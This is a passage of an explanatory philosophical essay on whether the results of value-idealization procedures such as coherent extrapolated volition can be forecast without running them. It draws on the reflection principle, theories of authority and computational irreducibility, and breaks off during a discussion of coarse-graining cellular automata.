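# Can the output of a value-idealization procedure be forecast without running it?

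## What would it mean to forecast the output of a value-idealization procedure?

A value-idealization procedure is a defined process that takes people's present values and returns what they would value if they knew more, reasoned better and had longer to reflect. Philosophers developed early versions to explain how someone can be wrong about what is good for them. Writers on artificial intelligence took up the idea because a very capable AI system would need some goal, and any goal its designers wrote down today would probably contain mistakes they would later regret. The AI, or a government, could instead act on what people would value after much better reflection.

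Nobody has carried out one of the ambitious versions of a value-idealization procedure, so anyone who wants to know what one would return has to rely on a forecast. A run is one full execution of the procedure as defined, and the output is whatever the run returns. A forecast is a statement about the output, ideally with a probability, that someone reaches without a complete run. A reliable forecast seems to make the run unnecessary, while an unreliable one may mislead people who base decisions on it. Both claims depend on details the general definition leaves open, such as who does the reflecting and how much of the output the forecaster tries to describe.

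### Ideal advisers, extrapolated volition and the long reflection

The simplest example comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004). Fred must pick one of two boxes, and he wants the diamond that one of them holds. He guesses box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for A but his "volition" is for B, because he would ask for B if he knew what the boxes held. His volition is easy to forecast because he lacks only one fact, and anyone can see what he would do with it. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer and asks what he would want the code of a safe superintelligent AI to look like. Fred would need years of education to answer, and different possible futures of the same Fred would write different code.

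Philosophers had built theories of the good on similar lines. Richard Brandt held that to call a thing good is to say that one would desire it after "cognitive psychotherapy". Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, describes a process in which a person takes the accepted science of the day, facts supported by public evidence and the principles of logic, and repeatedly and vividly pictures every item that could affect his desires. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, requires much more. He imagines giving a person, A, complete factual knowledge of himself and his surroundings, along with unlimited powers of thought and imagination. The resulting adviser, A+, says what he would want A to want if he had to step back into A's position. Zhuang, in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, summarizes Railton's view that something is good for A if a fully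 rational and fully informed A wants the actual A to desire it.

Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched and craves a glass of milk. His idealized adviser, Lonnie-Plus, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear liquids. On Railton's view, Lonnie-Plus would have this preference because of the facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances. A doctor could therefore predict the advice without any Lonnie-Plus to consult.

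Railton also sketches how such predictions might extend to the ideal adviser. People have fairly definite views about how someone's desires would shift after a small change in belief. A large change in belief can come about as a series of small ones, so predictions about the small changes might be combined to predict the effect of the large one, provided that the order of the changes makes no difference, which he calls "a big 'if'". With a general theory of how desires vary with beliefs, which he does not claim to have, one could drop the imaginary adviser and work from facts about A.

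In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith calls the general form of these views idealizing subjectivism, which holds that a thing is valuable relative to a person if, and because, that person would have certain attitudes towards it after some idealization procedure. The "because" means that the procedure's result makes the thing valuable. On one version of the view, being unsure of your own values is like being unsure what a computation will output. Carlsmith doubts that most people have anything so definite inside them. If he is right, the output a forecaster predicts would depend partly on choices that someone made when writing the procedure down.

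Coherent extrapolated volition, the design in Yudkowsky's essay of the same name, idealizes the values of humanity as a whole. An AI works out what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up together for longer. It then looks for wishes that cohere. Coherence depends on more than how many people share a wish, so a strong and settled preference in 10% of humanity might outweigh a minor, confused one in 60%. Yudkowsky calls the design an initial dynamic, meaning that its job is to find out what arrangement people want. The answer might be a different AI, a constitution, or a better procedure for extrapolating values. Predicting what sort of world the design would lead to therefore takes at least two forecasts, one of the replacement humanity would choose and one of what that replacement would do.

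Real people could also do the reflecting themselves. Writers on humanity's long-term future call an extended period of this a "long reflection", in which people, once safe from the most urgent dangers, debate what they value before doing anything irreversible. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay suggests an approach that would fit this, in which people take small steps, such as removing the risk of extinction, and those living in each improved situation ratify the next step. The reader warns that even the simple steps involve value judgements, and that in a group, early steps can shift the balance of power.

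### What a run consists of

For a forecaster, what happens during a run matters more than the philosophy behind it.

Some value-idealization procedures consist of actual deliberation. A patient in Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy thinks, and the citizens in a long reflection debate. Forecasting the output of such a procedure means predicting the opinions real people will later hold, much as a pollster might try to predict the result of an election several decades away.

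In other procedures, a run simulates people deliberating. Carlsmith considers defining a person's values as whatever ten copies of that person would want after thinking for a thousand years. The copies may not take any step of reasoning that another ten copies would reject after a thousand years of their own. He also mentions schemes in which large numbers of copies argue, vote, trade and bet. Forecasting the output of these procedures means predicting the result of a very long computation.

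The last possibility is that the run is itself an estimate. Nobody deliberates, in the flesh or in simulation, and an AI works out what the deliberation would have concluded by any method that is accurate enough. Anyone who wanted the advice of Railton's fully informed adviser would also have to estimate it, because no one can consult him directly. Carlsmith suggests that a being with full information would have to resemble a god, with a brain perhaps the size of a galaxy.

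Coherent extrapolated volition is also an estimate, though descriptions of it often suggest a vote among billions of improved people. Asked how the extrapolation works, Yudkowsky described an ideal case in which someone inserts new knowledge into your mind, has you think for a year, and watches what your opinions become after fifty years of growing up. He called this the result "we are approximating". He wrote that the aim is to pose the question so that approximating the answer becomes a matter of simple fact. Elsewhere in the essay, he says the extrapolation is supposed to "guess" what most people would eventually decide. GreaterWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a reference entry last revised in April 2026, similarly states that the AI "would predict what an idealized version of us would want".

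A preview is a forecast shown to people who must decide whether to adopt a procedure. The output of coherent extrapolated volition is itself an AI's prediction of what idealized people would want, so a preview of it is a prediction of a prediction, made with less computation. It can fail in two ways. The forecaster may misjudge what idealized people would want, or may judge that correctly but fail to anticipate errors in the output caused by the AI modeling people badly. A preview of real deliberation carries only the first risk.

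There is no sharp line between simulation and estimate. Yudkowsky pictures the AI making a detailed attempt to extrapolate individual minds and their social interaction, which it might do by running something very like a simulated debate. But he says he describes it this way because he is defining what he wishes to approximate. Much of the individual detail may turn out not to matter, and he wonders, without offering evidence, whether "extremely gross modeling from a tiny information base" would be enough to predict some aspects correctly. If it would, some forecasts should be possible with a small fraction of the computation a run requires.

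### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky named three quantities that describe how an extrapolation can fall short of a clean answer. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

Spread is the range of outcomes that an extrapolation leaves open. For example, there is spread if you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, but not if your choice is predictable. Spread can arise from quantum chance, from facts the predictor does not know, or from calculations too long to complete. Quantum chance is the same for every forecaster, but more information and computing power reduce the other two, so a question with wide spread for a panel of human experts may have very little for a powerful AI. Spread also depends on how people want to change. Someone torn between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City has a spread-out volition, but the spread disappears if they want to become nicer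 and, once nicer, would predictably move to Australia. Uncertainty about what kind of person to become can carry over into millions of later decisions.

Muddle is self-contradiction. For example, you might refuse a banana if you had one and complain bitterly if you did not. Better forecasting would not remove the contradiction, because even a perfect forecaster would correctly predict that you will be dissatisfied either way.

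Distance measures how hard it would be to explain your extrapolated volition to you as you are now. At short distance, you would readily agree once you heard the explanation. At medium distance, you would need a long education before the conclusion became obvious, and at long distance, you could not understand it. In Yudkowsky's example of medium distance, Fred has decided to kill a man called Steve and believes he is protecting others. An AI that can read Fred's mind finds that he hates Steve, that he rejects hatred as a reason for killing, and that the plan would horrify him if he felt less hatred. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the murder.

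Even a correct forecast is less useful when the idealized self is very different from the current one. Carlsmith imagines a vastly expanded version of himself who presents his ideal world, a mass of light patterns bouncing between microscopic mirrors. When asked to explain it, this other self says it is "kind of like happiness" and tries comparing it to abstract jazz. An accurate forecast of that output would leave its audience understanding little more than before.

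Given these quantities, the AI acts on wishes that many people strongly share, where muddle and spread are both low. Where humankind's future is unpredictable, it keeps options open and waits. Yudkowsky wanted a lower bar for prohibitions than for positive projects. If there were an 80% probability that our unimaginably distant future selves would place huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can follow, that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. When spread and muddle together are too large, the AI "does not guess". It leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way.

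Before he finished the essay, Yudkowsky stopped treating the rules that tie the AI's influence to the degree of agreement as fixed parts of the starting design. He came to see them as features of a pleasant world that humanity might choose. His later statement of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, keeps the core restriction that the AI should act only to the extent that most people, once extrapolated, would predictably want the same things. For example, if nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should keep people from being turned into paperclips without interfering with their pizza.

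The output of such a design is not necessarily easy for humans to forecast. The AI acts only on what it can predict, but it might be confident about conclusions that no human forecaster could reach. The rule does give outsiders a reasonable default. On a question where even a very capable predictor would find a wide spread of possible outputs, they can expect the AI to leave the matter open.

### An invented example and four things to forecast

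This section uses an invented case as its running example. A government proposes to use a simulation to settle its livestock policy. It picks 1,000 people at random, and computer models of them reflect together for fifty simulated years, the span in Yudkowsky's ideal case, on whether animals may be raised for food. At the end, they produce a yes-or-no verdict by majority vote and a detailed charter that sets out what the verdict means in practice. The animals have no vote. Arbital's rationale for excluding them is that if people ought to give weight to animals, people who reflect well will do so, whereas counting animals among the deliberators from the start could make a mistake permanent. The government could instead put the question to 1,000 real people for fifty real years, or ask an AI to estimate what they would say, but each of these would be a different procedure to forecast.

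One could forecast only the verdict. "There is an 80% chance that they say no" is easy to state, and a completed run would show which way the vote went. But a coin toss gets a yes-or-no verdict right half the time, so one success proves little. Arbital makes a similar forecast, arguing that a vegan has no need to seize control of coherent extrapolated volition to protect animals. Once superintelligence arrives, most people would gain little from hurting animals, so even a small group that strongly objects should be decisive. The argument is plausible, but it depends on a rule that weighs how strongly people care. Under the simple majority vote of the invented example, the same facts about what people want could produce the opposite verdict. So nobody can forecast a verdict from people's values without knowing how the procedure combines them.

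A second thing to forecast is the share of people who agree. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would find between 78% and 82% of the population agreeing with some proposition, even though it could not simulate any single person perfectly. This might work because individual differences tend to average out in a large group. Suppose that each of the 1,000 participants independently has an 80% chance of ending up opposed to raising animals for food. The standard deviation of the opposed share is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000, or about 1.3 percentage points, so the share would fall between 77.5% and 82.5% in roughly 95 runs out of 100. A forecaster could know this without being able to say how any particular participant will vote. However, the calculation assumes that the forecaster already has the 80% figure and that the participants make up their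 minds separately, which people who argue with each other for fifty years do not do.

A forecast can be close to the true share and still get the verdict wrong. An error of three points doesn't change the verdict if the true share is 80%, but can reverse it if the true share is 51%.

A forecast can also address broad features of the outcome, such as whether the charter treats fish differently from mammals, or whether it permits less than present law does. Yudkowsky made forecasts of this kind. He guessed that whatever humanity chose to succeed his initial dynamic would have a built-in bill of rights. He also called it guaranteed that something about the resulting future would horrify people alive today. The second forecast is safer but less useful, because it doesn't specify what would horrify them. Forecasters of broad features are tempted to be vague in this way, but a forecast has little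 value unless it is worded so that a later reader could show it to be false.

The full output is much harder to forecast. Suppose the charter contains 200 provisions, each of which could go one of two ways, and a forecaster has a 95% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. The forecaster will get about 190 right, but the chance of getting the whole charter right is 0.95 to the power of 200, or roughly 1 in 29,000. Whether 190 out of 200 is good enough depends on what the other ten cover. Yudkowsky's own example of a hopelessly detailed prediction is that in five years you will walk into a barbershop in Spokane.

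### Deciding before the output exists

These distinctions matter in practice because people must approve or reject a procedure before it has produced any output. Arbital presents this as an advantage. Its example is two scientists, Millikan and Nannikan, whose estimates of the electron's mass differ by a factor of a million. Neither would accept an AI with the other's figure built in, and a compromise figure would displease them both. They could still agree on an AI that reasons from evidence by the rules of probability, because each can accept the method while expecting a different answer. Arbital notes that they can agree more easily before the AI has produced its answer. Similarly, Alice will struggle to persuade anyone that an AI should follow her extrapolated volition over Bob's when nobody knows what either contains.

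A forecast reduces that ignorance. In the invented example, a livestock farmer and an animal-rights campaigner might both consent to the simulation when nobody knows what its verdict will be. If they then learn that a ban is 90% likely, the farmer has a reason to withdraw and the campaigner has a reason to press ahead.

Approving a procedure without any forecast of its output is also dangerous. Arbital describes ancient Greeks who build an extrapolating AI and refuse on principle to look at its output, and a design flaw then turns their world into paperclips. Other Greeks do look, and recoil because the future they see has no glorious deaths in battle. In both stories the output is already finished, so a single appointed "Last Judge" might inspect and veto it, whereas a forecast is made before there is any output to inspect.

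Yudkowsky discouraged people from guessing the procedure's output. On the mailing list where he discussed the design, he announced that anyone who wanted to argue about the output would have to pay his institute $10 for 48 hours, $200 for a year, or $1,000 for a pass until the Singularity. He thought such speculation was great fun but distracted from the technical work. He also doubted his own ability to forecast extrapolated values. After predicting how humanity would answer one hard question, whether infants should be left to develop according to their own undeveloped wishes, he added that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would not get all ten right.

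Even if everyone trusted a forecast, the voters would still have to decide whether the predicted change in their views would be an improvement. Carlsmith imagines a novel that reliably turns altruists into egoists without telling them anything false. An altruist could predict that reading it would make him an egoist and still not know whether the change would be an insight or a kind of brainwashing. Similarly, if the farmer heard that fifty years of reflection would probably end in a ban, he might conclude that raising animals for food is wrong, or that something in the simulation leads people astray.

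## If a forecast is reliable, is there any reason left to run the procedure?

The livestock farmer and the animal-rights campaigner must accept or reject the simulation before it has returned anything. They face a dilemma that applies to any value-idealization procedure:

1. People must decide whether to adopt the procedure before they have its output, so only a forecast can tell them what they would be adopting.
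2. Any such forecast is either reliable or unreliable.
3. If the forecast is reliable, people can act on it directly, and the run is redundant.
4. If the forecast is unreliable, it may mislead the people who rely on it.
5. Therefore, either the run is redundant or the forecast may mislead the people who rely on it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so avoiding it requires rejecting one of them. Premise 2 is too simple, because reliability comes in degrees and a forecaster might be excellent at predicting the verdict but useless at predicting the charter. Premise 4 is hard to dispute, though the harm depends on what people do with the forecast. Whether premise 3 is true depends on what the run is for, though it looks almost as hard to dispute as premise 4.

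### The case for acting on the forecast

Suppose the government has a forecaster whose predictions match the verdicts of completed runs 999 times in 1,000. The forecaster predicts that the simulated citizens will vote against raising animals for food. Running the simulation would cost money and almost certainly return the verdict ministers already expect. Ministers who ran it anyway would be like a doctor who knows that milk will make Lonnie worse but waits for Lonnie-Plus to confirm it. Waiting would be even harder to defend if the government had chosen fifty years of debate among real people, because the existing policy would stay in force all that time while everyone expected the debaters to reject it.

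Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, proposed a general rule of this kind in a 1984 paper called "Belief and the Will". Under his reflection principle, someone who supposes that they will later have confidence r in a claim A should, on that supposition, have confidence r in it now:

P(A | p_later(A) = r) = r

Here P stands for the person's present probabilities, and p_later(A) for the probability they will later give to A. If you are certain that you will be 90% confident of something tomorrow, you should be 90% confident of it today.

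A related rule covers people who are unsure what they will conclude. Multiply each possible later confidence by the probability of arriving at it, and add up the results. If the reflection principle holds, the total must equal present confidence:

P(A) = Σ r × P(p_later(A) = r)

For example, suppose a voter thinks there is an 80% chance that fifty years of reflection would leave her 90% confident that raising animals for food is wrong, and a 20% chance that it would leave her 15% confident. Her expected future confidence is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.15, or 75%, so she should be 75% confident now. If she is only 40% confident, she expects reflection to raise her confidence but has not yet taken that into account.

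In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, van Fraassen (1995) defends a looser version that also applies to people whose opinions are too vague for exact numbers. It requires only that your present opinion lie within the range of opinions you think you may come to hold. The voter's 40% breaks the stricter formula but meets this requirement, since it lies between 15% and 90%.

In his example, a weather forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain on the 6 p.m. news and updates the figure overnight for the 8 a.m. news. Suppose someone reads the forecaster's manual and finds that the morning figure will be below 20% whatever data arrive during the night. People deciding in the evening whether to take an umbrella want the best available estimate of the morning forecast. That estimate cannot be 50%, so the forecaster should lower the figure immediately.

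A value-idealization procedure returns values, so it matters whether the same reasoning applies to them. Van Fraassen describes a boy, Pierino, who values one block at three marbles and knows that in a year he will value one marble at three blocks. He sells three marbles for one block, and a year later he buys three marbles back for nine blocks. Each trade seems fair to him when he makes it, but he ends up with the same number of marbles and eight fewer blocks. By 1995, van Fraassen no longer wanted to rest his case on such trades, because they depend on a theory of decision that may be too simple.

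Expecting one's values to change is a weak reason to adopt the new values early. A ten-year-old who expects to prefer coffee to lemonade at thirty has no reason to want coffee now, unless the child thinks the later preference will be better informed or otherwise an improvement.

Beliefs raise the same difficulty. Ulysses knows that the Sirens' song will change his mind, and he has his crew tie him to the mast instead of adopting his future opinion in advance. The philosopher David Christensen used the example of a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Someone who knows they are about to take it should not start believing they can fly. *Reflections on reflection* (1994) records that Christensen and others attacked van Fraassen's principle for having such unpalatable consequences.

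The usual remedy is to limit the principle to changes of mind that a person has reason to trust. In *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, Spohn (2023) takes van Fraassen's original version to be about learning, or favorable changes in belief more generally. The principle then excludes the song and the drug but might still cover fifty years of careful reflection.

The case for premise 3 is strongest with that limit in place. If the campaigner trusts the simulation to improve people's judgement, she should already give its predicted verdict nearly as much weight as she would give the real one. If the farmer thinks the simulation leads people astray, he has no reason to follow either the forecast or the completed run. So once they have the forecast, neither seems to have much reason to run the simulation.

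The principle concerns a person's own future opinions, and the 1,000 participants are other people. To apply it here, the campaigner must also assume that they are something like experts, whose conclusions after fifty years are evidence of what she should think. She would then learn little from the verdict alone, because a 51% majority among people who have reflected well is much weaker evidence than a 95% majority. A forecast of the share who agree would be more useful to her.

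### Runs as measurements

Premise 3 is most plausible if the purpose of a run is to find something out. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, discusses David Enoch's watch analogy. You charge the battery and clean the mechanism because you want the watch to show the correct time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the correct time, whatever it showed would be right and you would have no need to improve it.

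Enoch uses the analogy to challenge theories that define what is good in terms of idealized desires. He thinks improving a judge makes sense only if there is already a right answer to find. Idealizing subjectivism seems to deny that there is one, because it holds that idealized desires determine the right answer.

On this view, an actual run can still be a measurement, because there is a fact about what people would want if they went through the procedure, whether or not they do. A completed run is one way to discover that fact, and a forecast is another. If forecasts almost always agree with completed runs, there is little reason to run the procedure just to learn the answer.

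Sobel defends idealization differently, saying that its purpose is to give people an accurate understanding of what their options would be like. He compares it to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might vary the order of the flavors, have the person cleanse their palate between them, and make sure nobody involved can steer the result. A friend who could reliably predict that the person would choose pistachio could buy the right ice cream without the test.

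Real people who debate for fifty years may come to understand reasons that a one-line forecast leaves out. If educating them is part of the procedure's purpose, a forecast cannot replace running it. A simulation educates the real citizens only if they study what happened in it.

### Runs as a source of authority

Pollsters often know with near certainty who will win a safe seat, but officials still hold the election because people's votes give the winner a right to the office. If running a value-idealization procedure is meant to confer authority in the same way, even a perfect forecast of its verdict cannot replace running it.

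The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a related objection when he replied to John Rawls that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Rawls had argued for principles of justice by asking what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes this thought experiment as "a hypothetical perspective" from which representatives of all adult members of a society reach a general agreement.

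In one of his examples, you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, when you did not know its value. On Tuesday you learn that it is worth far more. A court could not fairly make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because you would have agreed on Monday. But if you had signed a contract on Monday, your signature would be a strong reason to hold you to the price, even though you had misjudged your interests. The prediction that you would have signed might be accurate in both cases.

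Defenders of hypothetical agreement can reply that Dworkin mistakes its purpose. If well-informed people would accept a rule, that may show there are good reasons for it, even if it doesn't show that anyone has promised to obey it. For that narrower purpose, a reliable forecast works as well as running the procedure, because either can show that the reasons are persuasive.

In the discourse ethics of Jürgen Habermas, the German social theorist, a moral norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it as a participant in open argument. Habermas also insisted that the argument actually take place. One thinker can't replace it by working out what everybody would say, because the people affected need the chance to correct others' account of their interests and to have their own account criticized. For example, a ministry might assume in its model that a farmer is worried about income,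 and then hear from him that he is worried about losing a way of life his family has followed for generations.

If Dworkin and Habermas are right, premise 3 is false for some debates among real people. But that doesn't mean the government should run its simulation. The simulated citizens are models, and the real citizens have neither argued nor voted, so on Habermas's view the completed simulation lacks authority for much the same reason as the forecast. Even a real debate among 1,000 randomly chosen people would leave out most of the people a ban would affect.

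A simulation could still gain authority if real people agreed beforehand to accept its verdict. Similarly, people who agree to arbitration are bound by the arbitrator's decision, but not by a lawyer's prediction of it, however good the lawyer is. If the farmer and the campaigner both consented to the simulation, a government that acted on a forecast instead would be breaking the agreement, even if the forecast was correct. But they could also have agreed to accept the forecast, which would then have authority for the same reason.

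Yudkowsky wrote that coherent extrapolated volition has "no moral authority" and that he would not be obliged to change his opinions if he disagreed with its output. He saw it as emergency help for humanity until people were wise enough to decide by direct vote. Defenders of his design therefore cannot use the authority of a run to explain why a forecast would not be enough.

### Runs that create values

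A forecast might also fall short because reflection creates some of a person's values. Carlsmith ends up close to this position. He thinks people are still partly unformed and have to make choices that settle what they value, with no earlier fact for those choices to match. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed by the idea that his own idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self and the process that produced it. What you would want after idealization is one more fact about you, and you have to decide how to respond to it.

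Carlsmith supports this with a puzzle about a person who already has full information and asks what she should do. According to the theory, she should do whatever she would do with full information. Since she already has it, she asks what she would do, and finds that she would try to do what she should. She goes in this circle until she makes a choice.

Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that there was a single grand theory of morality to discover, and expected that people would have to find the answer "the hard way, by making the decision". He feared that if they always consulted their extrapolated volitions instead, the reply would one day be "The only answering procedure you know is asking your volition." The same problem arises for forecasts. If everyone in the simulation settled the question by predicting how the others would settle it, nobody would have done the thinking that the forecast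 was supposed to predict.

A choice that creates a value may still be predictable. A novelist's friends might correctly guess that her next book will end unhappily, although nothing made that the right ending before she wrote it. A forecaster only needs there to be a fact about what someone will choose, and there may be one even when there is no fact yet about what they ought to choose. But the forecast fails if the choice depends on accidents. Carlsmith suggests that the kind of inner parliament someone sets up to resolve their moral conflicts might depend on the weather or on what they had for breakfast. There would then be no single output to forecast, and running the procedure once would show only one of many possible outcomes.

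On Carlsmith's view, there seems to be no need to run a simulation of other people, because its output would be advice, and so would a reliable forecast of that output. Someone who thinks she has to form her own values has a reason to reflect, but she cannot meet that responsibility by having a computer model of a stranger reflect for her.

### When a small chance of error is worth a run

Even if the only purpose of running the procedure is to find the right answer, it may still be worth doing. A highly reliable forecast can be wrong, and the run may be justified if the error would be serious enough.

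Say that a wrong verdict on livestock costs 100 units and a run costs 0.5. Assume for now that a run always gives the right answer. A government that acts on a forecast with reliability p loses (1 − p) × 100 on average:

- At 99% reliability, the expected loss is 1, so paying 0.5 for a run is worthwhile.
- At 99.9%, the expected loss is 0.1, so the run costs more than it saves.
- At 99.5%, the two costs are equal.

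More generally, a run is worthwhile when the forecast's chance of error exceeds the cost of the run divided by the cost of a wrong verdict. So whether a forecast is "reliable" in the sense premise 3 requires depends on the decision. If a mistake would cost 1,000,000 units and a run still cost 0.5, the forecast would have to be more than 99.99995% reliable before the government could sensibly skip the run. An AI about to reshape the world permanently might be in that position. If a government could repeal a mistaken ban after a year, the mistake would cost much less, so a less reliable forecast would be enough.

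Delay can matter more than the computation a run requires. If the run were a fifty-year debate among real people, and we lost 0.1 units for each year of waiting, we would lose 5 units from the delay alone. With 100 units at stake, a forecast that was more than 95% reliable would be better. Slow deliberation among real people is therefore the hardest kind of run to justify as a way of getting information, even though it has the best claim to authority.

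This reasoning doesn't require the run to be infallible. Suppose the run gives the wrong verdict with probability e, and the forecast is equally likely to differ from the run whether the run is right or wrong. On a yes-or-no question, a forecast that differs from a mistaken run is correct, so acting on the run instead of the forecast lowers the chance of a wrong verdict by (1 − p) × (1 − 2e). With a forecast that matches the run 99% of the time, and the original costs of 100 and 0.5, a run is worthwhile if it is wrong less than 25% of the time.

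Running the procedure may also be worthwhile for the details it provides. A forecaster who is 99.9% sure of a vote against raising animals for food has not said what should happen to existing herds, or whether the ban should cover fish. If the forecaster gets ten of the charter's 200 provisions wrong and each mistake loses 0.1 units, the total loss is 1 unit, which is more than the run would use up. The government could reasonably act on the forecast verdict at once and run the simulation to write the charter. Or it could leave the charter to an ordinary legislature, if the legislature would make few enough mistakes.

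### Where trust in the forecast comes from

These calculations assume the forecaster is reliable, but someone has to establish that. Weather forecasters can compare their predictions with the next day's weather thousands of times. The obvious way to test a forecaster of value-idealization procedures is likewise to compare forecasts with completed runs, but nobody has completed a run of an ambitious procedure.

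The comparison would take many runs. A forecaster who is wrong 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of making 300 correct predictions in a row, so ruling out an error rate that high with 95% confidence would take about 300 runs without a mismatch. Ruling out an error rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000. At 0.5 units each, 300 runs would cost 150 units, more than the single wrong verdict the government wanted to avoid. The expense makes sense only if the forecaster will answer many similar questions or the test runs are useful in themselves.

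A good enough theory of how people's values change might also justify trusting forecasts of a run, just as medical knowledge supports a forecast of Lonnie-Plus's advice. We can also catch some bad forecasters without a completed run. If a forecaster puts the chance of a ban at 50%, but below 20% in every scenario they consider, something is wrong, just as it was with the weather forecast. Passing that test shows only that the forecaster is consistent.

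The general safety rule Yudkowsky proposed for AI designs was to trust nothing "until you see that it works better than you do". Applied to forecasters, the rule means that a particular run can be redundant even though some runs are still necessary. A government with a well-tested forecaster might run the full procedure on one question in twenty, chosen at random, to check that the forecasts were still accurate. At 0.5 units per run, these checks would add an average of 0.025 units per question.

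## Can the result of a long computation be known without carrying it out?

A forecaster can replace a run only by learning the output with less work than the run would take. The livestock simulation is a computer program, and its verdict follows from its code and starting data, just as the millionth decimal of pi follows from the definition of pi. Mathematicians and physicists have studied when a program's output can be found more quickly than by running it.

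Some long computations have shortcuts. Adding every whole number from 1 to 1,000,000 takes 999,999 additions, but multiplying 1,000,000 by 1,000,001 and halving the result gives the same total, 500,000,500,000. One feature of an output can also be much easier to find than the rest. The number 7^1,000,000 has 845,099 digits, but anyone can work out on paper that the last one is 1, because the last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the cycle 7, 9, 3, 1, and 1,000,000 is a multiple of four. Someone who wants to forecast only the verdict hopes for a similar pattern, which would let them predict the vote without knowing the 200 provisions of the charter.

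### What the time hierarchy theorem rules out

In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in their time hierarchy theorem that computers with more time can solve problems that no program can solve in less. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) gives a version for Turing machines, the idealized computers that theorists use to count steps. Let f(n) be the number of steps allowed for an input of length n. Raising the limit to f(n) × g(n) always makes more problems solvable, provided that g(n) grows faster than log n. For example, Turing machines can solve some problems in about n² log² n steps but not in about n².

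To see why there is no general shortcut, suppose a predictor could take any program with a limit of a million steps and report its yes-or-no answer after only a thousand. Someone could then write a program that runs the predictor on the program's own code and outputs the opposite of the prediction. This takes little more than a thousand steps, well within the limit, so the predictor is wrong about at least one program it was supposed to cover.

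Improvements such as better hardware can speed up a machine by a fixed factor. But Zwirn and Delahaye show that nothing can speed up a universal machine, one that can run any program, by more than a factor of about log² n.

The theorem does not rule out a shortcut for the livestock simulation. The contrary program defeats the predictor because its author designed it to, but simulated citizens who never hear the forecast cannot set out to defy it. If they could consult the forecaster during their debate, they might vote the other way out of spite. The designers can prevent this by keeping the forecast out of the simulation, but it would be much harder to keep it from real people, who could read about it in the news during a fifty-year debate.

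The theorem also describes how the time a problem needs grows as its inputs get longer, while a single run has just one input. Zwirn and Delahaye point out that the fastest program for any single finite result just prints that result. Either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" would therefore give the correct livestock verdict without the long computation, but the forecaster would have to know which one to use.

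### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, asked whether anyone can know the state of a system after n steps without working through all the steps before it. If not, the system is computationally irreducible. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) notes that this question applies to a single run of a machine with one fixed input, even though such a machine belongs to no particular class of time complexity.

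Wolfram studied the question with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all change together according to a fixed rule. In the simplest ones, each cell is black or white, and its next color depends only on its own color and those of its two neighbors. There are 256 possible rules of this kind. Under rule 110, a white cell turns black if the cell to its right is black, and a black cell stays black unless both its neighbors are black. Writing 1 for black and 0 for white, a single black cell grows like this:

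- 1
- 11
- 111
- 1101
- 11111
- 110001

After a few hundred steps, small moving structures cross a regular background and collide in complicated ways. With the right starting row, these collisions can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can. Nobody knows a general method for finding the color of a particular cell after a million steps that is much better than computing the million rows.

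*Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) uses rule 110 to test whether a neural network can carry out long chains of computation, because predicting rule 110's state after t steps is P-complete. If splitting the work among many processors could make this prediction far faster, similar methods would exist for every problem an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time. Most computer scientists doubt that such methods exist, but nobody has proved that they don't, so *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) goes too far in treating the absence of shortcuts as established. If most computer scientists are right and deliberation resembled rule 110, the government could not get its verdict much sooner by buying a million more processors.

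A program can avoid an automaton's own steps without saving any work. For example, it might pass through a series of states that each differ slightly from the automaton's, then convert the last one into the correct answer. Zwirn and Delahaye therefore propose a looser definition of irreducibility, under which an automaton can still count as irreducible when such a program exists. They prove that if a system meets their definition, no computation of its nth state can be faster than simulating it. An AI that followed a slightly altered version of every debate, year by year, would likewise do about as much work as running the idealization procedure.

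Wolfram conjectured from numerical experiments that most automata that look complex are irreducible. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that human deliberation is irreducible too. Irreducibility also concerns the exact state of a system, and a forecaster may need to know much less than that.

### Predictable behavior at a larger scale

In 2004, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, asked whether a blurred view of a cellular automaton might be predictable when the detailed view is not. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and looked for a way to replace each block with a single cell, throwing away some information. They then looked for a second rule that would correctly predict the blurred row. If A is the original rule, B the new one and P the blurring, the requirement is:

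P(N steps of A) = one step of B applied to P

For every possible starting row, running A and then blurring the result must give the same row as blurring the starting row and then running B. When this holds, B is called a coarse-graining of A.

Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to coarse-grain all 256 elementary rules and succeeded with 240. The other 16 were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and color reversals.

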